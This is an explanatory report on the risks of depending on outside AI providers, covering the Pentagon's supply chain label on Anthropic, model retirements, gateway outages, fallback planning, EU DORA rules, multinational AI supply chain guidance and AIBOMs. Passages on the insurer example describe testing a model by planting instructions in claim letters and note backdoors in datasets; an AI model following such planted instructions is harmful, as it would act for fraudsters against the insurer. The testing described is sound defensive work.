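A defence official quoted by Transport Topics said the military would not let a vendor put troops at risk by "restricting the lawful use of a critical capability". The Justice Department later argued that the restrictions might disable military systems during operations. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, says that no US company had publicly received this label before, and that Congress wrote the laws behind it to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

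Contractors first had to work out what the label covered. Hegseth's announcement barred them from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), interpreted it in *Where things stand with the Department of War* as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. On that reading, a company that built parts for the army could still use Claude to write its marketing. The Next Web (2026) reported that contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

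Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law allows | Excluding a supplier from defence contracts related to military information systems | Excluding a supplier from the Department's purchases, with possible extension to civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
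| First ruling | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocks the label | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label is unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Anthropic's win stands | The label is in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The two courts disagreed partly about what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The Department uses a version called Claude Gov, which runs where Anthropic cannot access it. Anthropic can restrict its use only by contract and cannot directly see what the Department does with it.

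By August the government had conceded that Anthropic had no hidden access and that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that had publicly criticised it. She ruled that the label was illegal retaliation for protected speech and that Hegseth had gone beyond the statute.

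The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, update it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but found no link between its public statements and the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

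Every maker of a closed model trains it and decides what goes into the next version. If that ability makes a supplier a risk, the majority's reasoning could apply to any provider in a dispute with the Department. Judge Lin considered whether there was reason to think the supplier would sabotage its product, which is closer to what most buyers want to know.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but this ruling drew a dissent and conflicts with another judgment. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not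 decided by 20 November.

Until it does, contractors have to follow the ruling that went against Anthropic. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that two standard clauses in some federal contracts and subcontracts may require a contractor to identify and report where its government work uses Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly. The contractor may also have to stop using them for that work if the Department says so.

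Whether this covers general office work depends on the case. If the furniture shop sold desks to a US army base under such a contract, it would need to ask a lawyer whether a Claude-based customer assistant counted. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### What a buyer could have known beforehand

Ordinary checks on Anthropic's security and reliability, such as a supplier questionnaire about encryption and uptime, would not have predicted either event. The Defense Department had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and had not identified any supply chain risk before 2 March 2026. In June the government objected to what users might make Fable 5 do, and there was no fault in the service.

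Newspapers had covered the quarrel with the Defense Department since January, so a contractor who followed the news had several weeks to find out where it used Claude. In June, Willison's first failed request came only four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. In Britain that was from 10:21 on Friday night to 2:59 on Saturday morning, so the furniture shop's staff would probably have found out from a customer. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If that request came before the order, Anthropic had some warning that its customers did not.

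A contractual uptime guarantee may not help much, because providers commonly exclude interruptions caused by government orders. An organisation can ask a provider whether its contract does this, whether it would refund customers, and how it would notify them. One with staff in several countries can also ask whether the provider could keep some of them connected under a similar order. If the provider could do so only by verifying each user's identity, the organisation has to decide whether to accept that.

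New models seem to carry more of this risk than old ones, since the June order and the GPT-5.6 request both concerned models at or near their launch. It is reasonable to keep important work on an established model for the first few weeks after a new release, and to use the new one only where losing it suddenly would be a minor inconvenience. The drawback is that important work goes without the better model for those weeks. Waiting would not have protected a defence contractor from the March label, which applied to all of Anthropic's products.

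An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines would have kept running through a shutdown like the one in June. A government can still forbid its use, as the US did for federal civilian agencies in its July 2026 order against DeepSeek's products. For most buyers it is cheaper to keep a closed model and have a tested fallback, preferably from a different company, since the next government order might cover every model that one provider sells.

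## Retired models, cut-off customers and outages

Governments rarely order a provider to withdraw a model, as the US did in June 2026, but providers often withdraw models for their own reasons. They retire old models on a schedule, end contracts with customers they no longer trust, and add new terms. They also have faults that stop the service for everybody. Customers usually get some warning of the other changes, but not of outages.

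### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that uses AI models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company cancelled its contract with Cursor because it did not trust the new owner to keep to its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said it would not supply Cursor with any future models.

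Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of the editor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had a reason to play down the loss, but programmers could still enter their own OpenAI key in Cursor and pay standard prices, or reach the same models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. This would not restore everything, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), because several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor itself supplies.

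On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the newest ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, mentions stronger protections on how the models and their outputs may be used. Neither company has said what the protections are, and they did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

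Companies that responded to the notice by moving their programmers off OpenAI's models in the autumn did unnecessary work, but nobody could have known that in August. A sensible response to such a notice is to take the steps that need little effort at once, finding out who uses the models and trying a replacement, and to leave the full move until nearer the date.

Other customers have lost access in similar disputes. AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes that Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, a rival coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal comparisons. Users of Cursor and Windsurf had no part in these disputes. Buyers of AI software can ask whether a vendor competes with its model supplier, and whether that supplier may cancel if the vendor is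 sold.

### How much notice a retirement brings

Providers retire models because old ones take up machines that could run newer ones. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for a specialised variant. It may retire a model with "preview" in its name with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it.

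People who use ChatGPT through a subscription get less time. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) gives the periods for two more models, and the table adds others for comparison.

| Model and service | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
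| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | 14 October 2026 | About four weeks |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| GPT-5 and o3 in the API | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |

The 92 days' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looks short compared with the promised six months, and OpenAI's list of retirements includes no explanation for the difference. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum in October that the company had not given the required notice.

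OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported on 17 September that OpenAI was moving users to other models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, the change affected anyone using the model through a subscription, including in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not software that used an API key. In early December the API version still had no shutdown date. A programmer using Codex through a subscription could therefore lose the model in October while a colleague using Codex with an API key kept it.

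A provider may also change the model behind a menu setting without changing the setting's name. In the forum post *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that ChatGPT had moved a chosen setting to a more expensive model without warning. Someone replied that the medium and higher reasoning settings now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One forum post doesn't show how many people noticed, but a company that has approved "GPT-5.5" for certain work should check which model its staff's settings currently use.

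Providers handle a model's last day in the API differently. Requests for GPT-5 will fail after 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators. Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 December, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports. Google's method keeps the furniture shop's chat window working, but nobody at the shop has tested the new model's answers, speed or costs. For a chat window, that is probably better than an error. A clinic that sorts referrals with a model might well prefer the error, since staff would notice it.

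The same model can have different retirement dates on different clouds. Microsoft sets its own schedule for the OpenAI models it hosts, closing them to new customers 12 months after launch and retiring them after 18. Amazon and Google also set their own dates for Claude models. OpenAI lets software look up a model's shutdown date, so a customer can have a program check every week rather than rely on an email that may go unread.

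### What a replacement changes

A new model can come with new terms. Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. If the furniture shop sent 500 customer questions a day, Anthropic would hold about 15,000 of them at any time, and an intruder could steal them or a court could order Anthropic to hand them over. An organisation that had promised its clients that no AI company would store their documents could stay on an older model, or change the promise and tell its clients.

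The price changes too. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini. According to TecAdmin, the price per million tokens rises from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. If each of the shop's 500 daily questions takes 3,000 tokens of input, mostly instructions and retrieved documents, and 300 of output, the yearly bill would rise from about $246 to about $821. GPT-6 Luna would do the same work for about $82. The increase is small for the shop, and checking that the new model gives correct answers will cost more in staff time. For a company that processes a thousand times as many requests, the increase would be more than half a million dollars a year.

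The replacements also lack GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning level, so programs that use it have to change. On Terra, a program that lets the model call tools has to use a newer version of OpenAI's API. Changing the model's name may be enough for most code, as TecAdmin thinks, but code that runs without an error can still produce worse answers.

The instructions are harder to move to a new model. Staff usually write an assistant's standing instructions by trial and error, adding a sentence whenever the model does something unwanted. If the old model wrote long replies, the instructions may include three requests for brevity, and a new model that is already brief may then leave out details such as the returns deadline. The tests are also fitted to the old model. A test that looks for the words "within thirty days" will fail a model that correctly writes "until 14 March", and a pass mark of 95% may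 just be what the old model scored.

It helps to run a sample of real questions through both the old model and its replacement, and to have someone who knows the subject judge the answers. An organisation should do this before the shutdown date, and save a few hundred of the old model's answers well before then, because nobody can query the old model afterwards.

Work stored with the provider can disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled its model-testing tool and its store for reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A customer who kept tests for GPT-5 there had to move them 11 days before losing the model. Fine-tuned models stop working on the same day as the model they were built on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Its notice gives 6 January 2027 as the last date for existing customers, though TecAdmin's December table lists 15 December. An insurer with a fine-tuned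 GPT-4.1 would lose it on 14 January, when it could no longer use that service to make another. The insurer needs to keep its training examples, since it can use them to fine-tune another provider's model.

Some stored content works only for the account that created it. OpenAI can return a reasoning model's intermediate steps to the customer in encrypted form, to be sent back with the next question. In February 2026 LiteLLM reported that its gateway had broken such conversations for some customers who spread their requests over several accounts, for example in different regions of Microsoft's cloud. If the gateway sent a follow-up to a different account, the follow-up failed because that account could not decrypt the steps, even though the model was the same. An organisation that keeps its own plain-text copy of each conversation can restart from that, but it loses the intermediate steps.

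### Faults in the gateway itself

A gateway like LiteLLM makes switching easier, but it adds another point of failure. LiteLLM has published frank reports of its own faults in 2026.

The one in early July probably cost customers the most. Providers store text they have recently processed and charge less to reuse it, which is called prompt caching. A coding assistant sends the same long instructions with every request, so most of its input is normally cached. Two versions of LiteLLM rearranged the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sent to Claude models on Amazon's cloud, so they no longer matched the cached text. For the customers who reported it, the share of input served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The answers were still correct, so customers could notice the problem only from the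 cache figures and the bill.

The size of the increase makes sense. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, as it did on GPT-5, input that is 90% cached costs 19% of full price. At 45% cached it costs about 60%, and at 25% about 78%, which is three to four times as much as before. The charge for output stayed the same, so the total bill rose by less. The fault lasted six days, so a customer that normally spent $1,000 a day would have lost roughly $6,000 to $12,000. A daily spending alert would have caught the fault on the first day, whereas a monthly review would have found it weeks after it ended.

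Several other faults affected people who used the gateway to avoid being tied to one provider. For about three hours in February, Claude Code worked with Anthropic's own service but failed through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because LiteLLM passed on optional settings from Claude Code that only Anthropic's service accepted. In another three-hour fault, the gateway rejected requests to a newly released Claude model, even from customers whose permissions covered every Anthropic model. A third fault broke every embedding request to vLLM, a program that organisations use to run open-weight models themselves.

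Another fault began on 7 September, when one large customer's gateways started running out of memory. The provider kept failing, so the gateways kept retrying, and at the same time a separate data store they relied on was unreachable. Because of a change made in August, the record of failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry. A single step of the program eventually requested 27 gigabytes of memory, a size that a one-kilobyte record would pass after doubling 25 times. The operating system shut the gateways down dozens of times over two days, and thousands of requests failed.

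LiteLLM wrote a fix on 3 September but left it out of the stable version it tagged two days later, and released it on 9 September. The outage affected only one customer and required an unlucky combination of events, but those events began with a provider's failure, which is when a customer most needs the gateway. A limit on retries would have contained the damage, as would a rule that the gateway stops calling a failing provider for a few minutes and uses another one.

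### How much a second provider helps

On 18 November 2025 ChatGPT and Claude, which come from rival companies, both became hard to reach because of a fault at Cloudflare, whose network they used. Cloudflare had changed a database's permissions, and the database then produced duplicate entries in a file used to detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size and crashed the software that read it. The worst disruption lasted about three hours, and Cloudflare took nearly six to recover fully. A customer who used ChatGPT's website and kept Claude's as a reserve could have lost both.

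A provider that is down 0.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a second provider is down equally often, and its failures are independent of the first one's, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that both providers depend on the same cloud company, and that the cloud fails 0.1% of the time. Its failures would stop both services at once and add 8.8 hours of outage a year, for a total of nearly 9. A third provider on the same cloud would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds but would not reduce the 8.8 hours. The money would be better spent on moving one of the two providers to a different cloud, or on finding out whether they share one.

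These figures also hold only if the switch takes no time. If the 44 hours came as 20 failures of about two hours each, and somebody at the shop needed half an hour to notice each one and change the setting, the shop would lose 10 hours a year even with two perfectly independent providers. An automatic switch avoids most of that loss, but it has to recognise failures that show up as slow or very short answers, and the switching software can fail too.

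An outage at one provider may make an outage at a rival more likely, even if the two share no supplier. When a large service fails, many of its customers turn to the same few alternatives within minutes. New accounts also often have low request limits, so the shop should ask its backup provider in advance for a limit high enough to carry its whole load.

### Choosing a fallback

The usual fallbacks protect against different things.

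| Fallback | If the provider's service fails | If the provider retires the model or ends the contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider's model | Works, unless the two share a cloud or network | Works | A second set of instructions and tests to maintain |
| The same model through another cloud | Usually works | May work for longer | Some features and settings differ |
| An open-weight model | Works, if the machines are separate | Works | Less capable, and idle machines cost money |
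| Staff do the task by hand | Works | Works for a short time | Slow, and staff may be out of practice |

The same model through another cloud is the easiest backup to set up, because the instructions and most of the tests carry over. It protects well against a fault in the provider's own service but poorly against a decision about the model itself. In June 2026, customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud company lost access to it along with everyone else.

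A second provider covers both cases, but the organisation then has to keep two sets of instructions up to date. Most organisations let the second set fall out of date and discover this only when they need it. One remedy is to send the second provider a small share of the real work all the time. For the shop, 2% would be ten questions a day, enough for somebody to notice within a week that the answers have become worse. The second provider would then hold customers' questions, so the shop would have another company to check.

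Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, CAISI put the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A model with last year's abilities is good enough to answer questions about sofas, but a software company that bought the newest model because older ones could not find the flaws in its code would notice the difference at once.

The cost of a backup depends on who runs the model. DeepSeek's R1 needs five large processors just to hold its weights. If each rented for $3 an hour, an illustrative price, keeping them ready all year would cost about $131,000, compared with the $821 the shop would pay for Terra. A smaller model on one processor would cost about $26,000. Using a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by use would cost almost nothing until an outage, so this is the sensible choice for a small organisation. It only helps if the host is on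 a different cloud from the main provider.

The manual process is the only option that needs no AI, and it tends to get the least attention. Answering 500 questions at six minutes each takes 50 hours, or nearly seven people for a day. The shop does not have seven spare people, but it could put up a notice with a telephone number, answer only questions about deliveries due that day, and leave the rest until the service returns. It could do this for a day or two, but not for a month. Somebody has to decide in advance which questions come first, and staff need access to the order system that the assistant used.

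The right choice therefore depends on how long the task can wait. A weekly report can be delayed until the provider repairs its fault, but a hospital cannot delay screening urgent referrals, so it should rely first on a manual process and treat a second model as a convenience.

### What EU law asks of banks

Financial companies in the European Union must by law plan for all of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. It covers digital services in general and does not mention any particular kind of AI model, but a closed model that a bank contracts to use through an API would normally count as one.

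DORA requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and mark those that support critical or important functions. Regulators can ask for the register. For the marked contracts, the firm must also record the subcontractors that matter to the service. For an AI assistant, these could include the company whose model the vendor's product uses and that company's cloud provider.

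Before signing a contract for such a function, the firm has to check for concentration by asking whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on the same supplier or closely connected ones. A bank that bought a chat assistant, a document tool and a fraud checker from three different vendors might find that all three run on one company's models. DORA allows this but requires the bank to weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

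The firm also needs a written exit plan for each important function, tested and reviewed periodically. The plan has to explain how the firm would move the work to another supplier or back in-house without interrupting its business. Copying a clause that promises the supplier's cooperation is not enough. For an AI service, a real test would include the slow parts of switching, such as rewriting the instructions, repeating the tests and reprocessing the documents with a new embedding model. It would be reasonable to time the test, because a plan that takes eight months to carry out is little use if the provider gives three months' notice.

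DORA also lets the EU's financial regulators supervise the suppliers on which the whole sector depends. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, EU regulators therefore examine Amazon's cloud business directly but not Anthropic. Being on the list does not guarantee that a supplier's service will stay available, and the bank remains responsible for its own exit plan whether or not a supplier is listed.

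## Assessing an AI system with the eight-country guidance

DORA requires financial firms to examine their suppliers, but it doesn't specify what to ask about an AI model. Cyber security agencies in eight countries have published such questions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued the first version of its guidance on AI supply chain risks on 16 October 2025. It published a revision on 5 March 2026 jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

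### Who the guidance addresses and what it asks

The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that outsource a whole system and supply only the training data. They expect each organisation to turn the listed risks into questions for its vendors, and to use its own risk assessment to decide which ones matter most. The guidance gives ten key questions, one for each risk.

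- **Data:** Where does the training data come from, and is it accurate and unbiased? How do you know that nobody has tampered with it? How do you limit the harm if someone extracts it from the model?
- **Models:** How do you know that a saved model file is safe? Has anyone maliciously changed the model? Could it be hiding malware? How well does it cope with unusual inputs?
- **Software:** Do the software and its dependencies add weaknesses?
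- **Infrastructure and hardware:** How do you keep the number of ways in for an attacker small?
- **Third-party services:** How do you avoid harm from another company's poor security?

Seven of the ten questions are about data and models, but the LiteLLM and Drift attackers got in through software and outside services. The agencies explain that they focus on what is specific to AI and that ordinary supply chain advice still applies. A buyer who used only the ten questions would therefore need to spend more time on the last three than their number suggests.

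The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists four new sections in the March revision. One recommends that organisations assess how sensitive their data is, who owns and controls each supplier, and which technical threats apply. Another recommends that they revise their risk management, including writing an incident plan for the AI supply chain. The other two recommend quarantining and testing outside data, and testing how a model performs before and during use. These last two are the most useful to a buyer because much of the work doesn't need a supplier's cooperation.

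### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose a regional insurer in Britain receives 120 claims a day. A classifier sorts the 400 attached documents into eight types, such as repair invoices and medical reports. The insurer made the classifier by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 20,000 old documents that a contractor had labelled. An open-source gateway then sends the text through an API to a closed model, which summarises the claim and drafts a reply for a claims handler to check and send. The insurer keeps the gateway, the classifier and the claims records on servers rented from a cloud company.

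The insurer cannot examine every part equally closely, so it needs a way to rank them. The agencies tell buyers to consider how sensitive the data is, because AI systems often hold a lot of data and have broad access to other systems. Their list does not include how much a system can do on its own, so the insurer has to add that.

The gateway comes first on both counts, although it contains no AI. All the text sent to the provider passes through it, and it holds the provider's key. The classifier reads medical reports but can only output one of eight labels, so a fault in it puts a document in the wrong queue. The closed model reads just as much and can write anything, but its drafts go to a handler before they reach the customer.

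Now suppose the insurer lets the assistant pay claims of up to £500 without a handler, and it pays 60 a day. A fault or a fraudster could cost up to £30,000 a day, or £150,000 if the accounts staff check payments only once every five working days. The same model from the same provider now needs a much closer check, including a trial with false invoices and planted instructions. A daily limit of £5,000, set in ordinary code, would cut the possible loss over those five days to £25,000, whatever the model does. A tool that rewords the staff newsletter needs perhaps an hour's checking.

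### The assessment, part by part

The table shows what the insurer might ask and decide before launching the version that only drafts replies.

| Part | Question | Evidence to ask for | Good answer | Poor answer | Who can check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the classifier | Has anyone tampered with it? | A record of each labelled batch | Names, dates and hashes; claims staff have checked a sample | "Our contractor is very experienced" | The insurer | Relabel two batches that have no record |
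| Classifier | Is the saved file safe? | Source, file format and hash | A safetensors file from the developer's account, with a matching hash | A copy from the contractor's laptop | The insurer | Accept after the usual intake procedure for outside models |
| Closed model | How well does it cope with unusual inputs? | Published test results and the policy on model changes | Results for prompt injection, a fixed version, notice of changes | "Our model is safe" | The insurer, for answers to its own claims | Use for drafts that a handler sends |
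| Gateway | Do its dependencies add weaknesses? | A full component list and the source of the release | A version pinned by hash, and a named person who reads security notices | The server installs whatever is newest | The insurer | Fix before launch |
| Cloud servers and processors | How many ways in are there? | An independent audit report and the insurer's own settings | Signed firmware and a separate network for administrators | A certificate for a different service | An auditor, for the cloud company; the insurer, for its settings | Accept after putting the classifier behind a login |
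| The model's provider as a company | Could its poor security harm the insurer? | Data terms, list of subcontractors, deadline for reporting a breach | Where it keeps the text, for how long, and who else receives it | A link to a general privacy notice | An auditor, in part | Keep injury claims out until it answers |

The row on the classifier's data also concerns leaks. Someone with enough access to a model can sometimes recover parts of its training data, or work out whether a particular person's record was in it. The agencies advise organisations to remove details the model doesn't need, or to train on invented records that follow the same patterns. The classifier doesn't need names or policy numbers to tell an invoice from a medical report, so the insurer can blank them out before fine-tuning. The insurer should also protect the classifier's file as carefully as the claims records, and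 have the contractor delete its copies.

The contractor says that the classifier is 96% accurate. The insurer's handlers test this by labelling 600 fresh documents and find 24 mistakes, which matches the contractor's figure. However, only 30 of the 600 are medical reports, the most sensitive type, and the classifier gets six of those wrong, an accuracy of 80%. With so few examples, the true figure could be roughly 60% to 90%. The insurer needs many more medical reports in the test before it lets the label decide which staff can open a document.

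The insurer has no supplier to question about the gateway, because the people who publish open-source software usually owe their users nothing. It has to look up the evidence itself, and can scan the package, read the project's security notices and compare the release with the public source code. It should not rely on a valid signature, since LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release of October 2026.

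The cloud company will probably answer with an auditor's report, and the insurer should first check which services and months it covers. A report that covers storage but not rented processors won't help the insurer assess the machines that run the classifier.

### What a supplier claims and what a buyer can test

Some of the answers in the table are only statements by the provider. For example, the provider may promise not to train on customers' text. The insurer cannot see inside the provider's systems, so it would probably learn of a broken promise only through a leak or a whistle-blower. An independent audit of the process that is supposed to enforce the promise is better evidence, though the provider usually pays the auditor and chooses what the audit covers.

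The insurer can run its own tests on anything it controls or can query. It can calculate a file's hash, look for unlisted components in a package, check whether the system refuses an old key, and plant instructions in sample claims. If testers plant instructions in 100 claim letters and the model follows none of them, its true rate of following such instructions could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would follow none in about one in 20 tests of this size. With 300 letters, the limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply only to the kinds of instruction the testers thought of, and a fraudster may think of others.

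Test results go out of date, so the agencies advise repeating the tests throughout a model's life. The insurer could send the closed model the same 200 old claims every month and have a handler compare the summaries. The insurer should keep those claims where the contractor cannot edit them, since any changes would make the comparison unreliable.

The agencies also recommend models that report on their own decision-making, such as reasoning models. This suggestion is weaker because the steps such a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. They may help a handler spot a mistake, but they come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence that it is sound.

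### The AI bill of materials

The agencies tell buyers to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system, and to keep it up to date. An AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of an ordinary program.

The G7's cyber security agencies outlined what an AIBOM should do in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The following May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its detailed contents, divided into seven groups. The first group describes the AIBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool. The second describes the whole system, including how data flows between its parts and to outside services. The others cover models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The groups contain 50 fields in total, although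 Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 in *Driving AI Transparency*.

If the provider supplied such a list for its closed model and the insurer wrote one for its classifier, some entries might look like this.

| Field | Closed model, from the provider | Classifier, from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and producer | Given | Given |
| Hash of the model | Withheld | Given, and calculated by the insurer |
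| The model it was built from | Withheld | A named open-weight model |
| Where the training data came from | Withheld | Unknown for the original model; old claims documents for the fine-tuning |
| Sensitivity of the data | Withheld | Medical and financial details |
| Security controls | Filters against prompt injection, which the insurer has not tested | Login, logs and a fixed list of outputs, which it has |
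| Performance | Uptime and speed as the provider measures them | Speed, and the insurer's test results |

An entry marked "unknown" shows the insurer a gap in its own knowledge, and one marked "withheld" gives it something to raise with the provider. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers all kinds of software, asks whoever writes a list to state whether they don't know a fact or have chosen not to disclose it. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, issued the document in July with partners in more than a dozen countries.

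SPDX and CycloneDX are the two formats in wide use. Software can read both, so an organisation can automatically compare its lists with notices of new vulnerabilities. A list in a typed document is of little use for this. Both formats now have fields for models and datasets, and some security companies sell tools that produce AIBOMs.

Nobody has yet settled the minimum contents of an AIBOM. The G7 list is voluntary, and the French agency ANSSI expects it to change, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). CISA's July document sets 17 fields for all software, including AI, but leaves any extra fields for AI to later work. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the G7 list could help with some duties under the EU AI Act. For some systems, the Act requires technical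 documentation on matters such as training data, but it doesn't specifically require an AIBOM.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list cannot serve as a minimum because it is described as "not mandatory". They also find fields such as "security controls" too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with basic facts such as names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers, and agreeing on the rest with industry and users. Friedman led the US government's early work on software lists, so he knows the difficulties well and has a stake in seeing the idea spread. Their criticism matters most to a government that wants to write a rule. The insurer can choose from the 50 fields, but it should name the ones it wants, because a supplier asked only for "an AIBOM" could send almost anything.

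An AIBOM is most useful when a component is reported to be unsafe. After the October attack on LiteLLM, an organisation with complete lists could have searched them for the malicious version within minutes. CISA wants lists to cover dependencies at every level because a component missing from an incomplete list may still be in the system.

The list cannot show how a system behaves. It may name the dataset in which someone planted a backdoor, but it won't reveal the trigger. It also cannot record what an agent does at a particular moment, because an agent can call outside tools, and other agents can start and stop within one task. The G7 group considered but left out a field for how much a system can decide by itself, which would have helped buyers judge the damage a compromise could do. A list may also be wrong even if its signature is valid, and the provider of a hosted service may change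 its software faster than it can issue new lists.

### What to put in the contract

The first five terms in the table are the guidance's examples for contracts with outside services. The last two come from its advice on suppliers and component lists. The insurer's wording is illustrative.

| Term | What the insurer might ask for | How it would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its data for training | No training on claims text | Probably only through an audit or a leak |
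| Where the cloud keeps its data | Storage in Britain, separate from other customers' data | Its own settings show the region, but not every temporary copy |
| Audit rights | A yearly inspection by the insurer or an independent auditor | Immediately, because the supplier would refuse |
| Continuity | Six months' notice before a model's retirement, and help with the insurer's exit plan | From the date of the notice |
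| Shared responsibilities | A list of who installs updates, watches the logs and cancels keys | In a rehearsal, or during an incident |
| Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Notice within 48 hours of discovery | By comparing dates afterwards |
| AIBOM and SBOM | A new list with each new version | A scan finds a component that is not on the list |

The term on training data matters a lot to the insurer's customers, but it is the hardest to enforce. The term on component lists is easier to enforce because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, a mismatch between the list and the product can itself count as a breach of contract. For suppliers who won't share a list, they suggest a milder clause requiring an internal inventory good enough to answer questions about new risks quickly. The insurer could then ask whether a product contains version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM and expect an answer the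 same day. This relies on the supplier's honesty, though a false written answer would at least give the insurer a legal claim.

A list of shared responsibilities takes little effort to write and can prevent a common failure. For instance, the provider logs the insurer's requests, and each side may assume that the other is watching for stolen keys. Without a paid support contract, the insurer cannot apply any of these terms to the gateway's developers, so it has to do that work itself.

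### Other documents a buyer may meet

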